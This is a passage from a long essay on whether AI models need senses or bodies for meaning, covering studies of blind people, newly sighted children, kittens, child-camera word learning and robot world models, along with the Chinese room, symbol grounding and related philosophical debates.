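Brain imaging suggests that sighted people keep two kinds of colour knowledge. In *Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain* (2020), Xiaoying Wang, Yanchao Bi and colleagues compared sighted people with people blind from birth or soon after. Some regions supported colour knowledge only in the sighted. Lu, Wang and Bi summarise the findings in *Object color knowledge representation in the brain of color-blind* (2023). They name the posterior fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, as one of these regions, and say that an area near the front of the temporal lobe holds colour knowledge in both groups. *Dual coding of knowledge in the human brain* generalises this into a theory in which one store comes from the senses and the other from language.

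The language-derived store holds more than a list of words. *Neural representation of visual concepts in people born blind* found that blind people represent "rainbow" in the same brain region as "freedom" and other things that nobody can sense. Activity within that region still distinguished the two, because a rainbow is an object and freedom is not.

In sighted people the stores appear to work together. *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex* (2025) reports that the visual store depends on a connection with the language system. But not every brain needs language to know the colours of objects. *Object color knowledge representation occurs in the macaque brain* (Zhao, Xin and colleagues, 2024) reports such knowledge in monkeys, which have no developed language system.

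According to these findings, someone who knows that roses are red but has never seen one has only one record of that fact, while a sighted person has two. A text model could at most have something like the record she has. A vision-language model also receives colour data, but the brain studies can't show whether its image encoder serves the same function as the second record.

### Colour-blind people, painters and GPT-3.5

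Most colour-blind people see some colours, so they fall between blind people and people with full colour vision. *Statistical or Embodied?*, a 2025 study by Ethan Nadler, Douglas Guilbeault and colleagues, used online surveys to compare colour-blind adults with colour-seeing adults, painters and a language model, which Stanford University (2025) identifies as GPT-3.5.

One task was to assign colours to words that have none, including abstract words such as "physics" and invented words. Invented words can still contain hints. In AIhub's interview *Statistical or embodied?* (2026), Guilbeault gave the example of "glicker", which suggests bright light because it resembles "glint", "gleam" and "glimmer". Another task was to interpret colour metaphors, both familiar ("on red alert") and new ("a very pink party"), and explain the interpretation.

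Colour-blind and colour-seeing people gave very similar answers. GPT-3.5 also strongly associated words with colours, though nobody had designed it to, but its associations often differed from those of both human groups. According to USC Chan, a division of the University of Southern California that took part, the model was better at interpreting a description of a party as very pink than a description of a meeting as "burgundy".

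Guilbeault argues that if colour-blind people relied only on the statistics of language, their answers should have been closer to the model's than to those of colour-seeing people. This assumes that two learners relying on language will give similar answers. GPT-3.5 was trained mostly on written text and was already an old model in 2025, while the colour-blind participants had spent their lives talking with people who see colour. Their answers could differ from the model's for those reasons, even if their limited colour vision contributed nothing.

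The painters interpreted new metaphors better than every other group. This is stronger evidence that experience matters, because the painters and the other colour-seeing adults all had normal access to colour and language. Mixing pigments and seeing the result may teach something that looking alone does not. But painters also talk and read about colour more than most people, and people who are good with colour may be more likely to take up painting. A study that trained beginners, some by painting and some by reading about paint, could separate these explanations.

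### Seeing what the hands already know

In 1688 the Irish philosopher William Molyneux asked Locke whether a man born blind, who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch, would recognise them by sight if he became able to see. The question is whether a person can use knowledge from one sense to recognise things through another, without any experience of the two together.

Held, Ostrovsky and colleagues tested this in *The newly sighted fail to match seen with felt* (2011) with young people in India who were born with treatable blindness. The tests took place within two days of surgery, when the participants could make out objects but still saw poorly. To allow for their poor eyesight, the researchers used shapes about 3 to 11 cm across, viewed from 30 cm away on a plain white background. The participants felt a shape without seeing it and then tried to pick it out by sight.

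At first they couldn't do so reliably, and Held and colleagues concluded that the answer to Molyneux's question is "likely negative" (quoted in The Brains Blog). But within days, the participants succeeded about 80% of the time, according to Discover's *When the Blind Can Suddenly See*. The neuroscientist Alvaro Pascual-Leone told reporters that this was too fast for much rewiring of the brain, and that the children were "not starting from zero".

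A later objection is that poor vision may have caused the first failures. To match a felt block with a seen one, a person has to see its solid shape, which stays the same while its outline changes with the viewpoint. Someone who has had eyesight for two days may see only coloured patches with edges. If so, the test could not show whether touch and sight connect, because the person saw no solid shape to match with the felt one. Flat shapes with raised edges would make this explanation easier to check.

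Either way, the children needed some experience but not much. Similarly, even a simple map from a vision network to a language model needs some training. The comparison is loose, since the children could also pick up the objects, turn them over and watch their own hands.

### Two kittens on a carousel

Richard Held had studied the role of movement long before, with Alan Hein. In 1963, they raised ten pairs of kittens in the dark, except for sessions in a lighted carousel. One kitten in each pair could walk, and its movements carried the other around the same circle in a gondola. Both saw much the same scenes, but only the walking kitten's view changed because of its own steps.

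The researchers then tested whether the kittens stretched out their paws towards an approaching surface, avoided the deep side of a "visual cliff" (a glass floor over a drop), and blinked when something came towards them. The active kittens behaved normally and the passive ones failed the tests. The passive kitten is the nearest animal counterpart to a network trained on video, which also receives views produced by someone else's movements.

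This famous result is hard to interpret because the passive kitten lost more than control over its view. Riding in a gondola may have made it less attentive, and any steps it tried to take didn't change what it saw, so it might have learned to ignore vision when moving. All three tests also measured what the kittens did. A kitten that walks over a drop may see the depth but fail to use it, just as a network's internal activity can carry information that does not affect its output.

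Hein's later work supports a narrower reading. In a progress report, Hein described evidence that kittens can't learn to reach for things by sight until they have learned to walk by sight. The passive kittens may therefore have failed to put out their paws because they had missed that earlier step, not because their vision was generally useless. Hein then examined whether eye movements come before both, as an innate link between seeing and moving. The passive kittens could at least act by moving their eyes, which a network trained on finished videos can't do.

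### The senses that remain

All these cases take away one thing and leave the rest, which limits what they can show about models. Suppose that knowing what "peek" means requires language and at least one sense:

knowledge = language and (sight or touch or hearing)

If knowing a word required some sense, but any sense would do, a blind person could know the word and so could a deaf person, but a system with no senses could not. Studies of blind people would give the same results if no sense were needed, so they can refute the claim that sight is necessary, but not the claim that some contact with the world is.

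The remaining senses and the body seem to compensate in part for a missing sense. Dutriaux and Bottini (2025), in *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals*, had people memorise phrases with their hands either at rest or behind their backs. Everyone found phrases such as "to take a guitar" harder to recall with their hands behind their backs. Hand position affected recall of "to see a guitar" only in blind people, which suggests that for them, as for Kelli, seeing has something to do with hands. But they recalled this phrase better with their hands behind their backs, so the hands don't simply replace the eyes.

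Colour also has social consequences for blind people. In the 1970s the psychologist Gloria Marmor asked blind participants how they knew which colours resemble each other. According to The American Scholar's *Describing a Visual World Without Vision*, they mentioned chance conversations about rubies and sunsets, and advice on how to dress to please sighted people. A text model may have read more about matching clothes than any of them had heard, but it doesn't wear clothes or deal with other people's reactions to them.

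## Models trained with a child's view, with actions or in robots

Studies of blind people and of kittens in a gondola examine learners that lack one kind of experience but have the rest. Researchers who train networks can instead start with a system that has no experience of its own and add one ingredient, such as a first-person view, a record of actions or a robot body. Ideally, they train two copies with the same design, amount of data and tests, so that only the added ingredient can explain a difference. Few studies manage this, because a network with a body usually also has different data or a different training goal.

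### Words learned from a child's camera

For a collection of home recordings that Sullivan, Mei and colleagues (2021) describe in *SAYCam*, three young children wore a head-mounted camera for about two hours a week. Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, trained a network on 61 hours from one of them, about 1% of his waking hours between the ages of 6 and 25 months. One part of the network turns a video frame into a vector v. Another turns the words spoken at that moment into a vector u. Training lowers this loss:

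loss = −log [exp(v · u / τ) / sum over all utterances u′ in the batch of exp(v · u′ / τ)]

Here τ is a scaling factor. The loss falls when a frame is closer to the words that went with it than to words from other moments. The network has to learn which object a word names from what tends to be in view when people say the word, because the training data has no labels linking words to objects.

In the test, the network had to pick which of four pictures matched a word. It got 61.6% right for 22 things and places in the child's own recordings. When the researchers shuffled the pairs of frames and utterances before training, the score fell to 26.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. CLIP, a similar network trained on 400 million pictures and captions from the web, scored 66.7%. The small network had mostly learned how things looked in one child's surroundings, because on photographs of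 64 kinds of object against a white background it scored 34.7%, while CLIP scored 99.4%.

Brenden Lake, the senior author, told Scientific American that today's models "don't need as much input as they're getting" to generalise usefully. He and Vong repeated the experiment with all three children in *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning* (2026). They found that a network trained on any one child's recordings could learn words and recognise some of the same things in another child's home. The choice of child affected the results more than the details of the network did.

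A larger study suggests that learning to see is harder than learning the words. *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (Frank, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used 2,441 hours of video from 48 children. One version of its network had an image encoder trained on 1.7 billion internet pictures and learned only the link to words from the children's recordings. It scored 81.6% on 60 kinds of object. When the encoder was also trained only on the children's video, the score was far lower, though still above chance. The gap remained when the test pictures came from the children's cameras. Both kinds of encoder could sort the test photographs into categories almost perfectly, so the weaker one seems to have had trouble mainly with the cluttered scenes in which people spoke.

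With present training methods, Lake's remark holds better for words than for vision. Children learn both, but they differ from the network in several ways, and the study can't separate the effects of those differences. Children inherit an evolved visual system, and they can pick up a cup and turn it round to see the other side.

Children and the networks also differ in when they improve. Frank and colleagues assume that a child is awake for 4,000 hours a year, so their whole collection equals about seven months of waking time. One-year-olds have had more input than that and recognise few of the tested words, but during their second year they improve much faster than any of the networks did with more data. Social skill may contribute to this. Only about a tenth of the frames showed something that the accompanying words referred to, and a network trained on just those frames, which another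 AI model had selected, scored 88.8%. A toddler can find such moments herself by following a parent's gaze.

### A million hours of video and 62 hours of a robot arm

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video, then added actions. In the first stage, the network learned to predict the features of hidden parts of a video, as the earlier V-JEPA had, but its predictions did not depend on a robot's upcoming actions.

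In the second stage, the researchers kept the video encoder fixed and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. People had steered the arm by remote control, and the recordings include failed attempts. The predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, receives the features z of the current frame, the position s of the gripper and a proposed movement a, and outputs the features of the next frame. To control an arm, a program gives the system a picture of the goal and searches for the movements that make this distance as small as possible:

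distance = ‖P(a₁ … a_T; s, z) − z_goal‖

P is the prediction of how the scene will look after T movements. The arm makes the first movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the search starts again. Craik's idea of trying out actions on an internal model describes this procedure quite well.

The researchers tested the system in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a model that imitates recorded robot movements.

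| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and put it down elsewhere | 80% | 15% |
| The same with a box | 65% | 10% |

The numbers are rough. The system succeeded more often at picking up a cup and placing it (16 of 20 trials) than at just grasping it (13 of 20). The difference could be chance, or it could reflect the help the system got on the longer task, where it received two intermediate pictures, one of the cup in the gripper and one of it near its destination. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked well. When the robot's base was out of view, the system could not reliably infer which direction in the picture corresponded to a given arm movement.

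Because the encoder stayed fixed, the robot recordings could not change how the network represented a scene. The network learned that representation from watching, and 62 hours of recorded action were then enough for it to learn a usable rule for how the arm's movements change the representation. The recorded actions came from people steering a robot. The comparison with Octo doesn't measure how much the watching contributed, since Octo also differs in design and training goal.

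*JEPA-VLA* (2026) made a cleaner comparison by keeping the same robot model and adding only features that V-JEPA 2 had learned from video. It reports that the features raised success by 7.4% on one standard set of tasks, and that on a real robot the model with the features did better than the one without them, despite training on a fifth as many examples. Training on videos of people can also supply behaviour that robot recordings lack. In *VLA-JEPA* (2026), a robot model first trained on such videos tried again after a failed grasp, while two competing models did not, because their training data contained no second attempts. According to the paper, trying again requires knowing when to do it but no new knowledge of physics.

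### LeCun, Li and their companies

Yann LeCun, who co-wrote *V-JEPA 2*, has long argued for this order of training. The paper opens with his view that a major challenge for AI is learning to understand the world and act "largely by observation". LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, when he left to found Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs in Paris. In a podcast quoted by KSAT in June 2026, he defined a world model as something that enables an AI agent "to predict the consequences of its own actions". He therefore wants a model to predict the results of an agent's actions, but thinks it can do most of its learning by watching.

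Fei-Fei Li emphasizes space more. In a June 2026 essay, she writes that language models learn the statistical structure of text, while world models learn the statistical structure of space and time, such as how a garden looks from an angle no camera has captured. She divides world models into renderers, which make convincing pictures, simulators, which reproduce the physical structure of a place so that robots can train in it, and planners, which predict what a robot should do. KSAT reports her view that renderers can't be trusted to teach robots much. This fits the tests in which good-looking videos showed balls climbing too high.

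Li founded World Labs and LeCun founded AMI Labs, so both have a commercial interest in the claim that text is not enough. The robot results support LeCun's more specific claim about observation fairly well, although he helped produce them while at Meta. Neither claim implies that a machine must feel anything or have a living body to represent the world.

### Networks that learned by acting

A network that learns what instructions mean by carrying them out might represent them differently from a network trained only on text. *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations* (Milano and Nolfi, 2026) tested this in a simulated room with coloured balls, boxes and keys. The network received a picture of its surroundings and an instruction such as "pick up the blue key", and chose one of six moves. The part that processed the instructions had no prior training on language. The network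 learned by copying a program that could already do the tasks, and reached success rates of 85% to 95%.

The researchers then compared how this network and several language models arranged the 108 possible instructions. They counted shared neighbours, as Huh and colleagues did for pictures and captions. Among the 15 nearest neighbours of each instruction, the network shared 68–70% with Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek according to the paper's table, and slightly more according to its text. Random vectors gave 13%. Milano and Nolfi conclude that language, vision and action lead to partly shared structures of meaning.

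The structure they share may be very simple. The 108 instructions combine six opening phrases, such as "go to" and "avoid", with 18 objects, so each instruction has 17 others that begin the same way. If two networks both ranked those 17 as nearest but ordered them independently, they would share on average 15/17, or 88%, of their 15 nearest neighbours, but would agree on the single nearest neighbour only 1/17, or 6%, of the time. The measured figure for the single nearest neighbour was 4–5%. Grouping the instructions by opening phrase could therefore account for nearly all of the result. An untrained network might also group them this way, because instructions that begin alike share words, but the study compared its network with random vectors, not with an untrained network.

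*Emergent Semantic Representations in World Models through Physical Interaction without Linguistic Supervision* (Fang, 2026) mainly compares a trained network with an untrained one. A simulated agent moved randomly in an empty room for 100,000 steps, and the network learned to predict its own next internal state from its current state and the move, without words or rewards. A linear probe could then read the direction the agent faced with 64.7% accuracy, compared with 54.7% for the untrained network and 25% for guessing, so most of the success came from the input picture and the network's design. Training had a clearer effect on how the network represented position. The correlation between closeness in the room and closeness in the network's activity rose fivefold, from 0.029 to 0.144, but remained weak.

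Exploration helped only when the agent covered enough of its environment. In a set of four rooms joined by narrow doorways, the random agent spent less than 3% of its steps outside the room where it started, and the probe for direction never passed 30%. A child would presumably explore the other rooms out of curiosity.

Another weakness is that Fang's network produces both the prediction and the state it has to predict, so it can reduce its error by making all its states nearly the same. The average distance between states shrank by 93% during training, and Fang accepts that longer training might have erased the structure. V-JEPA 2 could fail in the same way, so it takes its targets from a slowly updated copy of the encoder. More importantly for the role of action, Fang did not train a second network on the same pictures without the moves. The result shows that a network can learn some spatial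 structure while an agent explores, but it might have learned as much from a recording of that exploration.

### GPT-5.1 drives a small robot

The most direct way to test a model without a body is to connect it to a robot. Spinelli and Martins (2026), in *Embodied GPT-5.1*, connected OpenAI's model to a small robot with two driven wheels and a forward-facing camera, but no sense of touch. The model received a mission, such as finding a toy penguin and touching it, and one compressed picture at a time. It wrote a few sentences of reasoning, then gave one command, either to drive forward or backward for some number of seconds or to turn by some number of degrees. After the robot moved, the model received a new picture, along with all the earlier pictures and everything it had written. The run ended when the model declared the mission accomplished.

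In five trials of the touch task, the model failed once, when the robot got stuck against a table leg. In five trials of a second task, knocking the penguin over with the camera, the model succeeded twice, once found the penguin but did not topple it, and twice failed to find it. It steered clumsily, tending to drive forward while the penguin was off to one side, correct slightly and drive again, so the robot approached in a spiral.

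In two episodes, the model took account of how the robot's movement would change the view, which bears on the question in the paper's title, "Evidence of a World Model?" In one run, the penguin was slightly left of centre when the model drove the robot 60 cm forward, and it disappeared from the picture. The model wrote that the penguin must now be to the left, and turned the robot 25 degrees that way. In a run of the second task, the model drove the robot into the penguin, backed up 14 cm to check, found the penguin still standing, hit it again and backed up once more to confirm that it had fallen.

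Later in the first run, the penguin went out of view on the left again. The model turned too little to find it, mistook a distant toy on the right for the target and drove towards that. Spinelli and Martins wonder whether it failed to understand that the penguin could not have moved so far, or adopted a new target. In either case, whatever representation the model had of the penguin's position did not stop it from losing track of the penguin.

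Spinelli and Martins see "compelling evidence" of some spatial and physical understanding. Their study is good evidence of a limited form of competence, since a general-purpose model steered an unfamiliar robot through a real room, but it is much weaker evidence of an internal world model. A program with the rule "turn towards the side where you last saw the target" would also have turned left, and the model could read in its own notes which side that was. Backing up to look is sensible, but the model could have learned it from text, since people often describe such behaviour in writing. The study did not compare the model with a program that followed such a rule, with another model or with a person who saw only the same pictures. Four successes in five trials are also compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 38% and 96%.

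A better test would have the model predict the next picture before each move, for example by marking where the penguin will appear. The experimenter could then secretly make the robot turn twice as far as the model commanded. A model that tracks the effects of its commands should adjust its predictions to correct the consistent error. A robot following the simple rule would still find the penguin eventually, but the rule makes no predictions. Newer models may do better than GPT-5.1, but testing them would require the same controls.

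### What acting adds

Training on actions clearly improves control. V-JEPA 2 could not direct a robot arm until researchers trained it on recordings of one. There is less evidence that acting speeds up learning about the world in general. *JEPA-VLA* found instead that watching helps a model learn to act, by reducing the number of robot examples it needs.

Acting probably adds information that the camera misses, such as the force of a push. On video, a heavy glass pushed firmly can look like a light one pushed gently. *Touch-JEPA* (2026) compared a planner that uses information about touch with one based on V-JEPA 2.1, the successor to V-JEPA 2, on the same 50 scenes. The planner with touch succeeded at grasping and lifting in 43 of them, and the other in 27. In one example, the planner without touch squeezed harder than the test allowed and still did not lift the object high enough. But even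 the planner with touch got its representation of touch mostly from videos of hands and objects, with a limited amount of touch data.

Networks differ from kittens in how choosing their own actions can affect learning. Two copies of a network that start with the same parameters and train on the same records in the same order end up identical, even if one chose the actions and the other did not. Choosing can therefore matter only by changing which records the network gets. For example, a network could push the glass whose weight it predicts least confidently, while a network trained on another learner's pushes cannot select them. To measure this advantage, an experimenter could let one network choose its own pushes, train a second on another learner's pictures and motor commands, and train a third on the same pictures without the commands. If the second predicted the motion of new glasses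 better than the third, the commands would have added information. If the first did better than the second, choosing the pushes would have helped too.

The robots in these studies have much less contact with the world than a small child does. V-JEPA 2-AC received a picture and the position of a gripper, and GPT-5.1 had only pictures and its own notes. Neither could feel an object slipping or a table leg in the way, and neither has a body that can go hungry or get hurt.

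## Arguments over whether words and images can have meaning without senses

A robot with a camera has a little contact with its surroundings, but a model trained only on text has none. Some philosophers and linguists argue that such a model can't mean anything by its words, however well it uses them. Others reply that people can also talk about things they have never sensed, because speakers pass on a word's connection to the world along with the word. Pictures complicate the dispute, since a photograph depends on its subject more directly than a sentence does.

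### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagines himself locked in a room with some Chinese writing and a book of rules in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in questions, and he compares the shapes with the rules, copies out the shapes that the rules prescribe and passes them back. The rules are so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. His argument runs:

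1. A computer program consists of rules that apply to symbols according to their shape.
2. Searle carries out every rule that the computer would, and he understands no Chinese.
3. Carrying out such rules is therefore not enough for understanding Chinese.

The conclusion needs a further premise, that if Searle doesn't understand Chinese, nothing else in the room does. Proponents of the "systems reply" reject this premise. They argue that Searle is only one part of a system that includes the rule book and his notes, and that the whole system might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. His critics replied that someone can carry out a process without having the abilities of the whole process.

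The reply is stronger for representation than for understanding. Suppose the rule book contained the arithmetic of Othello-GPT, a small network that learned to predict legal moves. Searle could work through it on paper without learning that the shapes came from a board game. The numbers on his sheets would still carry information about the board, affect the next move and sometimes be wrong. His ignorance is good evidence that following rules doesn't give a person the experience of understanding, but it doesn't show that his notes represent nothing.

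### The dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could have meaning in themselves, and not just the meaning that people read into them. He imagined somebody who knows no language trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each entry explains one string of shapes with other strings of shapes, so the reader keeps looking up shapes without learning what any of them mean.

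The philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that Searle criticised all of AI without explaining "understanding", while Harnad criticised only programs built from symbols and thought the problem had a solution. He proposed connecting some basic symbols to two kinds of sensory representation. One kind preserves the shape that an object projects onto the senses, and the other picks out the features that identify its category. Language can then supply the meanings of other symbols. For example, someone who has learned "horse" and "stripes" by sight can learn from a sentence that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and recognise the first one she sees.

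One of the two premises of Harnad's argument is that the symbols' shapes are arbitrary, so their relations to each other reveal nothing about the world. This premise fits hand-written programs better than language models, whose vectors depend on how people use words. For example, people tend to report events in the order they happened, so the structure of a text carries some information about the structure of events.

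The other premise is that only the senses can connect words to the world rather than just to other words. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that a link between a word and a sensory representation is still a link between two internal states, so it doesn't explain how the sensory representation comes to be about anything. This seems slightly unfair to Harnad, because an object causes the pattern on the retina. But if that causal connection is what makes the representation about the object, we still need to ask whether the connection has to run through the system's own senses.

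### The octopus

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the argument to language models with a thought experiment in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is good at finding patterns, and it eventually learns to predict how one islander will answer the other. It then cuts the cable and answers in that islander's place.

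At first nobody notices. Then the other islander writes that a bear is chasing him and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus has no idea what a bear or a stick is, so it cannot come up with a useful answer.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and something outside language, in particular what the speaker intends to communicate. The octopus in their thought experiment receives only the expressions. They argue that nobody can learn a relation from examples of one side of it.

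The octopus story combines a prediction about performance with a claim about meaning. The prediction has held up poorly, since any current chatbot can give advice about bears and sticks. But chatbots can learn from the large amount people have written on both subjects, while the octopus had only two people's messages. Bender and Koller could reply that the advice still means nothing to the chatbot, but then their claim about meaning never depended on the octopus failing to help with the bear.

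They also describe a network that learns from Java programs without seeing any inputs or outputs, and then has to run one. Jin and Rinard's Karel model is not a counterexample, because its training data included the starting and final grids. But it does show how little information about inputs and outputs a learner may need.

The claim about learning from one side alone is too strong as it stands. If what speakers write depends on the state of the world, *s*, then the probability of a text is:

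p(text) = sum over all states s of p(s) × p(text | s)

A learner that receives only texts can sometimes infer the structure of a hidden state behind them, as Othello-GPT did with the board. But it can't infer from the structure alone which real things the hidden state corresponds to. The same lists of moves could come from a wooden board, a screen or a mathematician's notebook. Bender and Koller's argument is strongest on this point. The usual reply is that the learner doesn't have to work this out, because its words refer to whatever actually produced the texts.

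Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen defend that reply. As Rhee (2026) summarizes their argument in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, a model's inputs are more than bare strings because they have a history of use by people who referred to things. A schoolchild can refer to Napoleon without having met him or being able to recognize him, because her use of the name descends from other people's. But she has also used her senses to learn thousands of other words. Harnad's zebra example allows for a speaker who borrows most of her words, but it leaves open whether a system could borrow all of them.

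### Chalmers's pure thinker

Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, examines the premise that every possible thinker, including a machine, must have had the capacity to sense at some point. A person who loses her senses and goes on thinking is consistent with this premise. Aristotle and Aquinas tied human thought to the senses, but they believed that angels could think without any.

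By thinking, Chalmers means acts such as judging and wondering, and states such as believing, in which somebody takes an attitude to a claim like "the sky is blue". Sensing is harder to define because it usually combines three things: input from outside, rich sensory experience, and representations that work like pictures or dials instead of like digits. These don't always occur together. Visual imagery needs no input, for instance, and people can perceive things unconsciously. Chalmers counts a system as sensing if it has any one of the three, and he includes the sensing of one's own body. This broad definition makes his task harder, because his counterexample has to lack them all.

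The counterexample is the pure thinker, a being that thinks but has never had senses or even mental images. In the 11th century, the Persian philosopher Avicenna imagined something close to it, a man created fully formed in mid-air, with his eyes covered and his limbs held apart so that he could not feel them. Avicenna thought this man would still affirm his own existence. But the floating man has senses he isn't using, so Chalmers imagines an AI system with no inputs or outputs, which judges that one plus one is two and then proves that there are infinitely many primes.

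A system that thinks without senses seems conceivable, and Chalmers holds that whatever seems conceivable is possible unless something counts against it. He considers several theories that might count against such a system. On one theory, every concept consists partly of sensory experience, which is plausible for "red" but much less so for "two". On another, all thought depends on relations to the thinker's environment, which is plausible for "water" but not for "two". He gives similar answers to theories that tie all thought to tools, the body or movement.

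The pure thinker's thoughts would be limited. Chalmers adds a second being, the pure thinker/talker, which also understands and produces language but has no other senses.

| Kind of concept | Pure thinker | Pure thinker/talker |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers and logic | Yes | Yes |
| I, thinking, cause, truth | Yes | Yes |
| Red, loud, painful | Not fully | Partly, by relying on other speakers |
| Walking, dancing | Not fully | Not fully |
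| Space | As mathematical structure | Arguably the same |
| Barack Obama, water | Only through a general description | Yes, through other people's use of the words |
| "That person", said of someone in view | No | Only by taking over another speaker's "that person" |

The pure thinker could speculate about the outside world, but only in abstract terms, such as that certain laws relate certain quantities. Chalmers calls it a structuralist thinker. The talker can know much more, including history and science, though its grasp of "red" would resemble that of Mary, the scientist who has never seen colour.

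Chalmers concludes that a lack of senses is no reason to deny that language models think, though he doesn't claim that they do. In his view, if they can think at all, they can think about and refer to things in the world, but they would lack a full grasp of sensory concepts.

Chalmers's case for the pure thinker is less convincing than his point about "Obama". A critic who believes that meaning requires senses will say that he has imagined a machine shuffling numerals and merely described it as thinking. Chalmers presents the case as an overview and allows that a hidden connection between thought and sensing might still be found. His point about "Obama" relies on a real practice, since people learn names from newspapers every day. But all these people have senses, so their success doesn't prove that a speaker without senses could do the same.

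### The vector grounding problem

Language models compute with vectors instead of symbols, so Coelho Mollo and Millière restate Harnad's question for vectors. What could make a model's internal states, and the outputs that depend on them, be about things outside language, whether or not anybody interprets them? They leave aside whether models understand anything. They find five meanings of "grounding" in the literature, which apply to the word "rose" as follows:

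- Referential grounding connects the state for "rose" to roses.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects it to sensory or motor states, such as the look of the petals or the movement of cutting a stem.
- Relational grounding connects it to the states for "flower" and "thorn".
- Communicative grounding is what two people do when they make sure that they mean the same rose.
- Epistemic grounding connects the word to a store of facts about roses.

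They single out referential grounding because the other four kinds connect one representation to another, or rely on representations that already mean something. For example, a botanical database doesn't help unless its entries are already about plants. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees that only referential grounding matters, but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

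Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for referential grounding, which they take from theories of representation in biology. A state must carry information about a thing, as smoke carries information about fire, and it must have the function of carrying that information. In these theories, a thing's function comes from its history. The heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood kept past animals with hearts alive. The function also sets a standard for error, so a state that doesn't track its object is misrepresenting it, just as a heart that doesn't pump is failing.

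A text model meets the information condition indirectly. Roses affect people, people write about roses, and the writing shapes the model's parameters. Most people's thoughts about enriched uranium depend on a similar chain. But Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge in a 2026 post for The Brains Blog that the model's complete dependence on people is a substantial difference from the biological case.

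The function is harder to supply, because training on text rewards correct predictions about tokens rather than about roses. Coelho Mollo and Millière find a better source in the later stage of training, when developers make the model favour answers that people prefer. Suppose a user asks whether a limp rose can recover in water, and raters choose the more accurate of two answers. Training raises the probability of that answer. Over many such comparisons, internal states that help the model give true answers persist because they help. Their success depends on how roses behave, so on this account they acquire the function of representing roses.

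More tentatively, they argue that learning to predict text can be enough in some domains. Their reason, which is close to Sutskever's argument about compression, is that tracking a situation takes fewer parameters than memorising all the ways to describe it. Othello-GPT is their main example, but they grant that a game has fixed rules and ordinary text is much messier. The peer-reviewed version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), keeps the conclusion that language models can meet both conditions without images or a body.

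The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that fine-tuning contributes little to what models can do, so it would be odd if it separated systems with meaning from systems without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that impressive performance and meaning are separate matters, since some simple animals have meaningful internal states. This answer is fair, but a more serious difficulty is that the raters reward what they believe to be true. If most raters wrongly believed that sugar revives roses, training would favour the model that agreed with them. Its states might therefore have the function of tracking raters' opinions about roses rather than roses themselves, and wherever those opinions are correct, both functions lead to the same answers. Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of the blog post, makes the related complaint that engineers also tune the controllers of ordinary machines for successful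 behaviour, and that in both cases a human judges the success.

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept a strange consequence of their reliance on history. If a random process happened to produce a network with exactly the same parameters as a trained one, the copy would give the same answers, but its states would not be about anything. No probe or intervention could distinguish the two networks. Experiments can therefore establish that a state carries information and affects the output, but what the state has the function of tracking depends on how the network was trained.

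### Meaning as conceptual role

In *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that a concept's meaning comes largely from its relations to other concepts and doesn't have to start with reference. "Unicorn", for example, means something although there are no unicorns. On this view, whether a language model has meanings depends on how its internal states relate to each other, so the question can't be settled by looking only at its training data and objective.

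This view directly challenges the octopus argument, since a learner can extract relations between concepts from text. It also fits the finding that models sort everyday objects much as people do. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that roles are enough only for a few special words, such as "and", whose meaning consists in the inferences they permit. A word like "rose" also has to refer to some plants and not others.

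A word's role alone may not be enough to determine what it refers to. A distant planet might have a flower that looks, smells and grows like a rose but isn't related to one. Its inhabitants might call it a "rose" and write the same sentences about it that people on Earth write about roses. A model trained there could have the same internal relations as a model trained here, but it is natural to say they talk about different plants. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used a similar case, about water, to argue that meaning isn't only in the head. Chalmers agrees with him about words like "water", and holds that two physically identical talkers on such planets would refer to different things. Unlike Piantadosi and Hill, Chalmers also treats the content of a structural thought as something that can be true or false of the world.

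Conceptual role still explains something that reference does not. A person can refer to quarks with almost no idea of what they are. She lacks the connections between concepts that would let her draw conclusions about quarks, and those connections bear on understanding, in the sense of grasping why things are so.

### Referential profiles

Rhee, a physicist, tries to combine roles with reference. He thinks words don't simply "hook onto" objects, because the same word leads people to different things in different contexts. "Paris" may call up a capital, the Louvre or a town in Texas. He calls the whole pattern a referential profile, which includes the descriptions, memories, contrasts, inferences and corrections that direct speakers towards the same thing. People can't inspect each other's mental images, so they judge whether someone is referring to Paris by how she uses the word and responds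 to correction.

Rhee argues that models inherit such profiles from text, and he traces the process through the mathematics. For each candidate *v* for the next token, training adjusts the score behind the model's probability in proportion to:

(1 if v is the actual next token, otherwise 0) − p(v | context)

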